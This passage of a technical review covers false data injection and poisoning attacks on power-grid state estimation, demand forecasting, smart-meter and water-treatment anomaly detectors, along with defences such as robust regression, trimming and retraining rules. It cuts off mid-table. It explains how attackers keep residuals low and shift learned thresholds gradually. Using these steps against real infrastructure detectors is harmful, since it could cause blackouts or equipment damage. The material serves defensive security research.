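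A phasor measurement unit adds independent evidence because it measures the phase angle directly. A unit at substation B would measure about 30 while the falsified flows implied 42, so the residual would reappear. The attacker would also have to falsify the unit's measurements, which is possible without touching it because these units take their timing from civilian GPS signals. *Hidden Attacks on Power Grid* (2014) notes that an attacker can imitate those signals.

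### The nonlinear model

Real power flows depend on the sine of the phase-angle difference and on the voltages at both ends, so a more accurate estimator uses a nonlinear model, z = h(x) + e. A false change calculated from the linear model does not fit this model exactly, and the misfit grows with the size of the change. The linear approximation of the sine is off by 0.2% for a difference of 0.1 radians and by 4% for 0.5 radians.

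Sources disagree about how well a nonlinear model protects against linear attacks. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) describes these attacks as easy to detect with the nonlinear model, while *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (2015) predicts detection only when the shift is too large. The best evidence comes from Teixeira and colleagues, who tested a linear attack on real control-centre software that used a nonlinear estimator and readings from a simulated grid.

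The researchers targeted the reading for a line that normally carries 260 MW. When they falsified only this reading, the software missed errors of up to 20 MW but detected and removed the reading when the error exceeded 30 MW. They then changed seven readings at five substations together, using a crude linear model that ignored the grid's current state. The software raised no bad-data alarm for errors of 50, 100 or 150 MW. At 200 MW, the estimator failed to find a solution, which an operator would notice.

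The nonlinear model thus limited the attack, but only at more than half of the line's normal flow. Another part of the software might have revealed the attack sooner. Warnings about what would happen if equipment failed rose from 2 to 10 at 100 MW and to 27 at 150 MW, because the false state looked dangerous.

An attacker can also use the nonlinear relations to choose the false readings. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that the residual test then loses its power to detect them, as in the linear case.

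Neural networks that generate false readings tend to smooth out the small random errors of real meters, and the unusually small residuals that result may expose some attacks. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) tests for residuals that are too small as well as too large, an idea that *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) shares. On a simulated 14-bus grid with different kinds of noise, the two-sided test caught 70% to 88% of falsified readings, with false alarms on 4% to 6% of normal ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an estimator that runs every five minutes would raise about 14 false alarms a day. The test can't detect the original attack, which adds Hc to real readings and so keeps their natural errors.

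### An unreported line outage

A large residual can also come from a wrong model, as it did when ECMWF's forecasts of the 1999 storms were wrong. Suppose the line from B to C fails in the small example, but the estimator's model still includes it. B still uses 10 MW and C 70 MW, now all supplied directly from A. With the same small errors as before, the untampered readings are 11, 69, 1 and 80.

The estimator's model still includes three working lines. It returns the same estimates as before, 30 and 50, with a sum of squared residuals of 1,083. The meter on the failed line correctly shows almost no flow, but its reading has the largest normalised residual. If the software removes that reading, the other three fit the model perfectly, and the estimator reports a flow of 58 MW on the failed line.

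Unreported outages disrupted a real estimator on 14 August 2003, the day of a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that at about 12:15 MISO's estimator, which was still under development, produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. MISO coordinated reliability for the Ohio utility FirstEnergy and others. A 230-kilovolt line was out of service, but the model still showed it as working. An analyst corrected this and had a good solution by 13:00, but he had switched off the automatic runs every five minutes while looking for the problem and forgot to switch them back on before going to lunch.

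When staff restarted the automatic runs at about 14:40, the estimator could not find a solution. A second line, Stuart–Atlanta, had touched a tree and tripped at 14:02, and the model didn't include this outage either. An engineer suspected that line, but an operator mistakenly said it was in service. They confirmed that it was out only after calling the neighbouring coordinator, PJM, at about 15:30. The estimator was fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

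The loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant effect on flows in FirstEnergy's area. According to the task force, it contributed to the blackout only by helping to disable MISO's estimator, which left MISO unable to see how precarious FirstEnergy's system had become. The readings were right, and a telephone call about the state of the line resolved the problem.

### Residuals from a time-series foundation model

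A filter can also look for attacks by comparing each reading with a forecast from earlier readings instead of with the other meters. The coordinated attack in the example leaves the residuals between meters unchanged, but it makes the reported flow from A to B jump from 31 to 43 MW.

Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, use TimesFM, a Google model trained on billions of data points from many fields, to make these forecasts. It needs no training on the grid's own data and no knowledge of the wiring. They intend it as a second detector alongside a conventional one based on a physical model. It works as follows:

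1. Collect enough readings to fill the context, the stretch of recent history from which TimesFM makes its forecasts.
2. Forecast each channel one step ahead over a period assumed to be free of attacks, and measure how the forecast errors vary and how they move together across channels.
3. For each new set of readings, combine the forecast errors into one score, much as in the chi-squared test, and sound an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.
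4. Add the new readings to the context only if no alarm sounds.

The last rule keeps readings that look false from influencing later forecasts.

The first test of the detector used a simulated weight on a spring with three sensors. In a replay attack, the attacker records normal readings and sends them again in a loop while the real system does something else. TimesFM began raising alarms steadily 20 steps after the attack started, about when the recording first repeated. The conventional detector raised alarms for only three steps. TimesFM also had a lower false alarm rate, 0.5% against 2.8%. The fourth rule may partly explain why its alarms were steady, because once the context stops updating, the forecast stops following the weight's motion.

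Researchers tested TimesFM on a simulated 14-bus power grid with 34 channels, using an attack designed to do as much damage as possible without alerting the conventional detector. The conventional detector sounded no alarms, while TimesFM detected the attack in all ten trials. TimesFM's false-alarm rate was slightly raised on the grid, which the researchers attribute to a short calibration period.

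The attacker in that test did not know about the second detector. In a further test on the spring, with a single sensor, the attacker could query TimesFM's detector and tried to evade both. The error the attacker could cause fell by a factor of about 91, from 0.637 to 0.007. This is encouraging, but the attacker had only 20 rounds to improve the attack, and nobody repeated the test on the grid. The grid tests were also very short. Each step lasted 0.02 seconds, so the context covered two seconds and the stealthy attack about one. The tests therefore do not show how the detector would handle an attack that builds up over hours.

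### The context rule after a lasting change

Anand and colleagues did not test the detector on a line outage or any other real, lasting change. It would probably handle one badly, because readings that set off an alarm don't enter the context it uses for forecasting. When the line from B to C fails in the small example, the flow from A to B drops from about 30 MW to 10 MW and stays there. The first reading of 10 MW sets off an alarm and is left out of the context. The next forecast therefore uses the same old readings and is again about 30 MW, so the second reading of 10 MW also sets off an alarm, as does every later one. This detector may never accept the new level, whereas the rolling median filter described earlier accepts a new level once it fills more than half the window.

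Replacing the flagged readings with forecasts would make the problem worse. Anand and colleagues also did this with TimesFM's forecasts after an alarm, and when an attacker controlled the spring's only sensor, it gave a better estimate of the spring's true motion than using the false readings. After the outage, though, the same method would show the operator about 50 MW on the line from A to C, which is actually carrying 70 MW and might be close to overloading.

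The rule offers less protection against gradual poisoning, because readings that don't set off the alarm still enter the context. In the spring tests, each accepted entry was 80% reading and 20% forecast. Suppose, for simplicity, that the forecast equals the latest entry and the alarm sounds when a reading differs from the forecast by 3 MW. An attacker who always reports 2.5 MW above the forecast moves the context by 2 MW each time, or 20 MW after ten readings, without setting off the alarm. A real outage that changed the readings by 20 MW would set it off immediately, and the rule would keep those readings out of the context.

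An operator could set the detector to restart after an alarm has lasted, say, an hour. It would then adapt to the outage, but it would also accept false readings as normal if an attacker kept them up for an hour. A safer rule would restart it only after someone had independently confirmed the change, as MISO eventually did by calling PJM.

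## Electricity demand forecasting under attack and in extreme weather

Models that forecast electricity demand are trained on control centres' archived records of the load, which is the amount of electricity customers use. Utilities use these forecasts to schedule power stations, trade electricity and plan new capacity. Accuracy matters most in severe cold and heat, when a grid comes closest to running short. But such days are rare and their readings lie far from the rest, so an outlier filter may remove those readings from the training data.

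### What a demand forecaster learns from

Many studies use a model called Tao's vanilla benchmark, after the forecasting researcher Tao Hong. Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, set it out as a linear regression with 289 variables. In outline,

load = trend + calendar effects + aT + bT² + cT³,

where T is the temperature. The calendar effects cover the month, the weekday and the hour. The coefficients a, b and c also vary with the hour and month, so a cold January evening can add more load than an equally cold May afternoon. Training consists of finding the coefficients that best fit a few years of hourly load and temperature.

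A competitor might raise the loads in the historical data to make the model forecast too much demand. The utility would then pay for generation and upgrades it doesn't need and sell surplus electricity at a loss. A saboteur might instead lower the loads so that the model forecasts too little demand, and Luo and colleagues warn that the resulting shortage of capacity could lead to brownouts or blackouts. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) cites a 2018 cyberattack on a major US provider of load forecasts as one reason for concern.

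### Steering a forecast through recent readings

Much of this research goes back to *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016), which shows how an attacker can best distort a time-series forecast. An autoregressive model predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last few. In the paper's example, the forecast is 0.5 times the latest value minus 0.6 times the one before. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast for Wednesday is 0.4. The model then uses that forecast to predict −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday. If an attacker changes Tuesday's value to 3, the forecasts become 0.9, −1.35 and about −1.2.

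Despite the paper's title, the model's weights stay fixed and the attacker changes only the values it starts from, so this is false data injection rather than data poisoning. The attacker chooses the changes that minimise

Σ wᵢ (forecastᵢ − targetᵢ)² + cost of the changes,

where wᵢ is how much the attacker cares about day i. Because each forecast is a linear function of the starting values, standard software can find the best attack exactly. Alfeld and colleagues tested this on US natural gas prices from 2014, using a model with five past values. The attacker wanted two spikes of 0.15 in a ten-day forecast and could raise the past prices by only 0.1 in total. The attack came very close to the best forecast possible for that target.

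In one example, a paper mill owner who trades electricity could influence the demand forecast by switching on heaters or cutting production. The meters would report the mill's consumption correctly, so no filter could identify the readings as false, even though the owner changed the consumption to mislead.

An attacker can also alter the temperature data used in a forecast instead of the load data. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) found that changing the input temperatures by a few degrees could shift a forecast drastically. In simulations of grid operation, this led to higher operating costs or to load shedding, in which the operator cuts off customers. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) examines the same kind of attack after a blackout, when operators use forecasts to decide how many customers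 to reconnect at once. If the forecast is too low, they may reconnect more demand than the grid can supply.

### Benchmarks with a poisoned load history

Luo, Hong and Fang began testing poisoned training data with a benchmark published in 2018, *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks* (Hong, 2017). They multiplied randomly chosen loads by random factors, then forecast a whole year with four models: linear regression, a neural network, support vector regression (which ignores errors below a set size) and fuzzy interaction regression. Support vector regression withstood the attacks best, closely followed by linear regression, and fuzzy regression did worst. None of the four gave satisfactory forecasts when the attack was large.

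The 2022 paper by Luo and colleagues shows how quickly ordinary regression loses accuracy when its training data is poisoned. They trained models on hourly data for 2005 and 2006 from a public forecasting competition and tested them on unaltered data for 2007. With clean training data, the forecasts were off by 5.2% on average. When the attacker raised 40% of the training loads by an average of 25%, the error grew to 9.2%. It reached 17.4% when the average increase was 50%, and 27.5% when it was 75%.

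The table compares ordinary regression with four alternatives for increases averaging 50%. Repeated biweight regression refits several times, giving little or no weight to readings with large residuals. Absolute-error regression minimises the sum of the absolute errors instead of the squared errors. Luo and colleagues' weighted model adds weights to a form of support vector regression.

| Average forecast error | Clean data | 40% of loads raised | 60% raised | 80% raised |
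|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 5.2% | 17.4% | 27.4% | 37.2% |
| Repeated biweight regression | 5.3% | 5.2% | 21.9% | 35.3% |
| Absolute-error regression | 5.3% | 5.2% | 10.4% | 31.2% |
| Support vector regression | 6.3% | 6.9% | 12.9% | 28.7% |
| Weighted model | 5.4% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 19.3% |

The weighted model's result at 60% is surprising, since methods that rely on agreement usually fail once most of the readings are false. The model still worked here because the increases varied so widely that the true readings formed the tightest group. With 70% of the loads altered, its error was 9.6% when the increases had a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, but 28.3% when the standard deviation was 25 points. An attacker who raised all the chosen loads by a similar amount would therefore do much more damage.

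These attacks are also unrealistic because altering 40% of two years of hourly data means changing about 7,000 readings, which would probably require access to the database. Raising randomly chosen hours by 50% would also produce jumps that a simple check on hour-to-hour changes could often catch. Jiao, Tang and colleagues, in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, add a less conspicuous ramping attack, in which the false increase grows steadily and then shrinks. At 1% an hour over 24 hours, it would peak at 12% without any sudden jump.

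On clean data, the weighted model was almost as accurate as ordinary regression, with an average error of 7.06% across 18 mostly residential zones, against 7.00%. But the average over a year would rise by only 0.1 percentage points if the error tripled from 5% to 15% in the most extreme 1% of hours, and Luo and colleagues did not report errors for extreme hours separately.

The weighting method used by Luo and colleagues gives reason to expect larger errors in extreme weather. It first fits an absolute-error regression and measures how far the size of each reading's residual is from the median size. It then gives each reading a weight of e^(−u), where u is that distance divided by the median distance. A reading with a u of 1 gets a weight of 37%, and one with a u of 5 gets 0.7%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some untouched readings may get low weights. If the first fit underestimates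 demand in severe cold, readings from those periods will be among them.

### Trimmed regression

TRIM, which Jagielski and co-authors introduced in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), removes suspect readings completely. It looks for the subset of the data that a model can fit best. As *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) describes, the user supplies an estimate ε of the number of poisoned points per clean point. With n points in total, the method works as follows:

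1. Choose n/(1 + ε) points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the residual of every point, including those left out.
3. Keep the n/(1 + ε) points with the smallest residuals and fit the model again.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the total error stops falling.

Suppose a utility has load readings for ten days. The eight mild days lie exactly on a line, with load rising by 0.5 GW for each degree the temperature falls. On the two severely cold days, extra electric heaters push the load well above that line. The user sets ε to 0.25, so TRIM keeps eight points. In this run, the random starting set leaves out the days at 18°C and −6°C.

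| Temperature (°C) | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | −4 | −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load (GW) | 41 | 42 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 46 | 47 | 48 | **58** | **61** |
| Residual after first fit | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.9 | **2.1** | **3.6** |
| Residual after second fit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **6** | **8** |

After the first fit, the two cold days have the largest residuals, so TRIM drops them. The second fit passes exactly through the eight mild days and the process stops. (An unlucky start can end differently. If the starting set leaves out the days at 6°C and 4°C, TRIM keeps the cold days and drops those two for good. Running it from several starts and choosing the fit with the smallest total error avoids this.)

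The next cold day is forecast to reach −8°C. If load keeps rising as it did between the two cold days, it will reach 64 GW. The trimmed model forecasts 54 GW, which is 10 GW too low. A straight line fitted to all ten days would forecast 60.3 GW, which is 3.7 GW too low.

Now suppose an attacker invented the two high readings and load really follows the line from the mild days. The data are identical, so TRIM drops the same two points and again forecasts 54 GW.

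| Forecast for −8°C | If the cold-day readings are true (load 64 GW) | If they are poison (load 54 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| With trimming: 54 GW | 10 GW too low | Correct |
| Without trimming: 60.3 GW | 3.7 GW too low | 6.3 GW too high |

A model that allows a curved relationship between temperature and demand, like the vanilla benchmark, could fit the real cold days better, but only if the filter left them in the data.

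*Manipulating Machine Learning* reports that TRIM kept the mean squared error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's for every attack, model and data set tested. In those tests, the attacker added points to the training data. A load history has only one reading per hour, so an attacker has to overwrite true readings, which TRIM can't recover.

### Choosing how much to trim

TRIM's results depend heavily on ε. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* tested estimates of ε from 0 to 0.10. When the estimate was too low, some poison stayed in the data. When it was too high, TRIM removed genuine points, and the error could rise because some of them were informative.

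Jiao and colleagues faced a similar problem with an earlier method that gives less weight to a fixed share of the readings, those with the largest residuals. With the share set at 20%, it would reduce the weight of 1,752 hours a year even without an attack. The method is a variant of Huber's, which ECMWF adapted for weather observations. In simulations by Jiao and colleagues, it did no worse than the classic Huber method when there was no attack, and much better when the attacker changed many readings by large amounts.

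In the later *Cyberattack-resilient load forecasting with adaptive robust regression* (2022), Jiao, Tang and colleagues estimate how much of the data is contaminated and then trim that proportion of readings. This method outperformed standard robust regression under a range of conditions. *Robust regression for electricity demand forecasting against cyberattacks* (2023) also found that methods with data-driven settings generally did much better than those with fixed ones.

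Estimating the contaminated share avoids having to guess it, but doesn't show whether an unusual reading is false. In the ten-day example, an estimate based on residuals would probably put contamination at two days in ten, whether or not the cold readings were poison.

### Lockdowns and power cuts

Even accurate readings may be a poor guide to future demand when they come from an abrupt change in electricity use. In spring 2020, electricity demand in several European countries fell by 10% or more when governments closed shops, offices and factories to slow the spread of COVID-19. An attacker could have produced a similar pattern by lowering the recorded load.

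Suppose a utility trains on 100 weeks of data, and a lockdown cuts demand by 15% in the last eight. A trimmed regression that drops 10% of the weeks would drop all eight lockdown weeks, and its forecast for the ninth week of lockdown would be about 18% too high. Keeping the eight weeks would barely help, because ordinary regression would average them with 92 normal ones and still forecast about 16% too much. If the utility trained on only the last 12 weeks and trimmed a third of them, it would forecast correctly, because the trimmed regression would drop the four normal weeks.

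When the lockdown ends and demand recovers, that last model becomes the worst of the three. The best way to treat the lockdown readings therefore depends on how long the lockdown will last, which the load data can't show.

During a severe freeze in Texas in February 2021, power stations and gas supplies failed, and the grid operator ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off customers. The cuts peaked at about 20,000 MW. The recorded load fell even though people needed more electricity for heating. The meters correctly measured the electricity customers received, but a demand forecaster needs to know how much they would have used without the cuts.

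Suppose the earlier example also includes a day at −8°C when customers want 64 GW, but the utility can supply only 50 GW and cuts off the rest. The recorded load of 50 GW is 4 GW below the line from the mild days, while the readings from the two cold days without cuts are 6 and 8 GW above it. If TRIM may drop two of the 11 days, it gets the smallest total error by keeping the day of the power cuts and dropping the other two cold days. The new model then forecasts 51.2 GW for the next day at −8°C, nearly 13 GW less than customers will want.

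Scoring models against recorded load would also favor the less accurate model. A model that correctly predicted demand of 64 GW on the day of the cuts would appear to be off by 14 GW, while the model trained only on mild days would appear to be off by only 4 GW. A utility can correct for this by adding its estimate of the disconnected demand to the recorded load before training.

Luo and colleagues' main tests and Jiao and colleagues' earlier simulations used competition data that end in June 2008, so they couldn't measure how the methods would have handled either event.

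### The cost of robustness in mobile-phone traffic

In *Breaking Boundaries*, Ilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured errors in forecasts of hourly calls in Milan, with and without an attack. They used data from 100 mobile-phone base stations, with seven weeks for training and one for testing. Each forecast used the call volumes from one, two and 24 hours earlier. They call the attack poisoning, but in the tests it altered the inputs of trained models, by up to 30% of the range of the training data.

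They compared an ordinary forecaster with three defences. The first was a forecaster trained entirely on altered inputs. The other two used a classifier to flag suspect inputs. One repaired flagged inputs with a neural network before passing them to the ordinary forecaster, and the other sent them to the forecaster trained on altered inputs. The table gives mean squared errors when the attacker changed all three values in each affected input.

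| Forecaster | No attack | 20% of inputs altered | 50% altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0173 | 0.0367 | 0.0662 | 0.1145 |
| Trained on altered inputs | 0.0509 | 0.0523 | 0.0544 | 0.0579 |
| Classifier and repair | 0.0188 | 0.0347 | 0.0507 | 0.0760 |
| Classifier and second forecaster | 0.0234 | – | 0.0559 | 0.0889 |

Training on altered inputs made the forecaster very stable, but it nearly tripled the error when there was no attack. Interpolating between these results suggests that this forecaster would beat the ordinary one only if the attacker altered more than about 37% of the inputs.

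The classifier with repair reduced accuracy much less, raising the error without an attack by only 9%, even though the classifier in a nearly identical version wrongly flagged 39% of the clean inputs. Ilbert and colleagues attribute these false flags to the large natural variation in call volumes. The repair evidently did little harm to most of the wrongly flagged inputs. Sending flagged inputs to the second forecaster raised the error by 35%, so the response to a false flag can matter as much as how often false flags occur.

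These errors are also averages over a single test week. Ilbert and colleagues didn't report whether the classifier flagged real surges in calls more often than ordinary traffic, or how much the repair flattened those surges.

### Smart-meter detectors that tolerate poisoning

A robust detector can also raise false alarms more often. In *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh studied a detector for false readings from household electricity meters, using data from 200 homes. The detector uses the ratio of the harmonic mean of the homes' consumption to the ordinary mean. If two homes each use 2 kW, both means are 2 kW and the ratio is 1. If they use 1 and 3 kW, the ordinary mean is still 2 kW but the harmonic mean is 1.5 kW, so the ratio falls to 0.75. The ratio usually falls when some meters start to report too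 little.

The detector calculates this ratio for each day and compares it with a normal range for the time of year. It adds up the amounts by which recent days fall outside the range and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. It learns the threshold from the totals in its training data.

A poisoner can exploit this last step by lowering some meters' readings during training, which produces larger totals and leads the detector to learn a wider threshold. Later false readings can then pass unnoticed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that lowering readings widened the upper threshold as well as the lower one, so it also made readings that were too high easier to hide.

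To limit the damage, they changed the loss function, the formula that determines how strongly each training total affects the threshold. They tried the Huber loss and the Cauchy loss, which gives very large totals even less influence than the Huber loss does. They also tested versions that weight errors above and below the threshold differently. The Cauchy loss without this weighting best limited the financial loss from undetected attacks.

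But it also caused many more false alarms when nobody had poisoned the data. The table gives the average time between false alarms in a test on data from 2016. Bhattacharjee and colleagues record this time as 364 days when a detector gives only one false alarm.

| Loss function | Days between false alarms, with weighting | Without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 364 | – |
| Squared error | 364 | – |
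| Huber | 364 | 45.5 |
| Cauchy | 45.5 | 45.5 |

The most poison-resistant version gave a false alarm about every six weeks instead of about once a year. Bhattacharjee and colleagues advise utilities to weigh the extra false alarms against the low probability of a poisoning attack.

Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee, in *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection*, later reduced the cost. They used a weighted version of the biweight and combined the losses with a harmonic mean, which limits the effect of a long poisoning campaign. Without poisoning, the new detector went 241 days between false alarms, compared with 116.5 for the weighted Cauchy version and 239 for weighted absolute error. It also limited the losses from undetected attacks better than the Huber and Cauchy versions after two, four and six months of poisoning. (The Cauchy figure differs from the earlier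 45.5 days because, they explain, they didn't clean the data this time.)

This is good evidence that a detector can resist simple poisoning without many extra false alarms in an ordinary year. But neither paper breaks the false alarms down by cause. A heat wave during a school holiday, with some homes empty and others running their air conditioners all day, would also lower the ratio. Nobody has measured how often the robust thresholds would flag this as an attack.

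## Attack detectors at a water-treatment testbed that learn from new data

The smart-meter detectors learned their thresholds from one fixed stretch of past data. Industrial plant operators often retrain their detectors on recent readings. An attacker who can falsify a sensor for long enough can therefore change what the detector treats as normal, a little with each retraining.

Much of the research on this problem uses recordings from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The plant purifies water in six stages, each with a small control computer that reads the sensors and operates the pumps and valves. The public data set records 51 channels every second over seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers carried out 36 attacks. In several of these, the attacker falsifies a water-level reading.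 If the sensor on a full tank reports a low level, the controller keeps letting water in and the tank overflows.

### The autoencoder and its alarm rule

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers, then tries to rebuild the input from them. If it trains only on data from normal operation, it learns regularities that let it compress that data, such as a tank's level rising while its inlet valve is open. It then rebuilds normal readings accurately but leaves large residuals when readings occur in unusual combinations.

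Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, use a common alarm rule. At each moment the detector takes the largest residual in any channel. It raises an alarm only if this value stays above the threshold for a whole window:

min over times in the window (max over channels |reading − reconstruction|) > threshold.

They scaled each channel so that its normal values ran from −0.5 to 0.5, and their usual threshold was 0.2, or a fifth of that range. If the largest residuals at four successive moments are 0.31, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.29, a detector with a window of four raises no alarm because 0.18 is below the threshold. The rule avoids false alarms from brief spikes, but it also misses real disturbances that are just as brief.

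The chi-squared test on a power grid relies on equations that engineers derive from the grid's wiring. An autoencoder learns the corresponding relationships from data, so false data can change what it learns.

### Why operators retrain, and what gets in

A detector that never learns from new data goes out of date through concept drift. Kravchik and colleagues cite a comparison of two data sets recorded at different times on the same testbed. A detector trained on the older set was useless on the newer one until it was retrained. Drift can appear within days. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) had to exclude five SWaT attacks from their tests because the channels involved behaved too differently in the training and test recordings.

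The usual precaution, retraining only on readings that raised no alarm, keeps out large, sudden falsifications. But the detector checks each new batch against what it has already learned, so gradual poisoning gets through, as it would with the similar rule for the power-grid detector. Mixing old data with the new slows the poisoning but doesn't stop it.

### How far false data can move a detector

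Researchers studied this problem in computer networks before they studied it in water plants. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested ways of poisoning a detector of unusual network traffic and developed a defence. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns in how channels vary together, and treated anything those patterns didn't explain as suspicious.

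Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how quickly an attacker can move a simpler detector. It keeps the average of its past data points and accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed distance, the radius, of that average. The attacker does best by adding points just inside the boundary, always on the same side. With D as the distance the attacker wants to move the average, measured in radii, and n as the number of points the detector starts with, the number of false points needed is

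- at least n(e^D − 1) if the detector remembers everything, and
- nD if it keeps only n points and updates its average at a constant rate.

The table applies both formulas to a detector that starts with 1,000 points, assuming that the attacker supplies all the new data.

| Distance moved | False points needed, unlimited memory | False points needed, fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
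| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

With unlimited memory, each new point counts for less than the one before, which protects the detector but also makes it adapt ever more slowly to legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed memory as a compromise. If the memory is ten times larger, an attack needs ten times as many points, but the detector also needs ten times as many legitimate points to adapt.

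The attacker's position is much worse if honest data keeps arriving too. Let ν be the attacker's share of the new points. Each false point pushes the average outwards by 1/n of a radius, while an honest point pulls it back, on average, by D/n. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the average can be expected to move no further than

D = ν / (1 − ν).

An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can therefore move the average by only 0.11 radii, however long the attack lasts.

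This calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. If the average moves far enough, some honest points fall outside the boundary and no longer pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the detector return to an earlier safe state and stop updating for a while if the false-alarm rate rises above a set limit. With a limit of 0.5%, the attacker with 10% of the data can move the average by at most 0.117 radii.

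They tested the theory on real web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. They calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack with a calculated minimum of 15.2%, simulated poisoning failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, so the formula was quite accurate in that case.

This protection may not apply to a water plant. A web server still receives legitimate requests during an attack, but someone who controls a tank's only level sensor supplies every reading of that level. For that channel ν is 100%, and there are no genuine readings to correct the average. The limit would help if the attacker falsified the sensor only some of the time. Otherwise the detector has to rely on other channels to show that the level is false.

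### Early resistance at SWaT

Kravchik and Shabtai tested whether using several channels would protect an autoencoder. Their attacker knew the model and its retraining schedule, and could falsify a sensor but not the rest of the plant's data. The detector retrained only on readings that had raised no alarm. The attacker tried to make the detector accept one of ten attacks from the SWaT recording without causing false alarms on normal data.

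Poisoning could not hide any of the ten attacks at full strength. When Kravchik and Shabtai made the false changes smaller, four attacks went undetected, one of them without poisoning. Adding two related channels to the model blocked the three that had relied on poisoning. Lowering the detection threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 exposed the fourth, and poisoning could not hide it. They concluded that detectors based on the physics of a plant "cannot easily be manipulated".

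### Later success

A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) found in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that such detectors could be poisoned after all. They used seven of the attacks, all on water-level sensors, and autoencoders that took 2 to 30 successive readings at a time. Their simpler method moved the false readings in steps from normal values towards the planned attack. It succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations of attack and sequence length, and in 16 of those it needed fewer than ten poisoning samples. Each sample was a stretch of false readings long enough to imitate the signal's normal cycle.

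Part of the difference lies in the attacks themselves. In 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai used the false values from the recording, most of which were far outside the training range. One level sensor reached 1.81 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1. In 2021, Kravchik and colleagues applied similar changes to normal data instead, and no change was larger than the width of the normal range. Their tests on artificial signals suggest that this matters. When the false values stayed within the normal range, poisoning could hide changes of up to 0.9, but when they went beyond it, the largest was 0.5. (The network's output limits made more than 0.5 impossible there.)

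The poisoning also had different starting points in 2020 and 2021. The SWaT recording contains only the false values during an attack, not the true ones, so the 2020 poisoning had to start from readings that already resembled the attack. In 2021, it could start from normal operation.

Extra channels offered less protection than the 2020 study suggested. In that study, a model with four channels resisted poisoning for two attacks on the first tank, but in the 2021 study, poisoning succeeded against a model with the same four channels. The studies differed in several ways, so their results don't show how much each difference contributed. The later study is probably a better guide to what a capable attacker could do, because someone who controls a sensor can usually see its true readings and start from them.

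### When the plant reacts

Both studies used stored data, in which a false level reading doesn't affect the other channels. In a running plant, the controller acts on the false reading, and the other channels change as a result. Kravchik and colleagues studied this in 2022 using a standard computer simulation of a chemical plant. In one attack, a flow meter reports too much flow, so the controller closes a valve and liquid backs up behind it. When the false readings stop, the valve opens wide, and the rush of liquid overfills the next vessel and shuts down the plant.

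These reactions make poisoning harder because the attacker has to predict how the other channels will respond, and too strong a false signal can shut the plant down before the detector has learned to accept it. Kravchik and colleagues trained additional models to make these predictions and used 4 to 11 poisoning samples to hide each of four attacks. Three of the attacks then raised no alarms. Alarms for the fourth fell from 349 to 71, and the remaining alarms came just before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

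This attacker again knew almost everything about the detector. In a test on artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues prepared poison for an autoencoder and used it on a different type of neural network. The attack was still detectable in all 70 configurations. But the poison reduced the second network's residuals by a similar amount, so keeping the model secret helps but may not be enough.

### Slowing the attacker down

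Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences. The simplest was to lower the threshold, which forced the attacker to take smaller steps and blocked some attacks completely. On the SWaT data, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 caused no false alarms.

Longer input sequences also generally made poisoning harder, at a small cost in accuracy. The cost shows in the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of attacks the detector catches):

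F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On SWaT, the average score was 0.846 for an autoencoder given one reading at a time and 0.824 for one given 40, where a perfect detector scores 1.

The third defence runs two autoencoders, one on short sequences and one on long ones, and raises an alarm if either detects an anomaly. The table gives the number of poisoning samples an attacker needed to hide a false change in artificial signals.

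| Detector | Change of 0.4 | Change of 0.5 |
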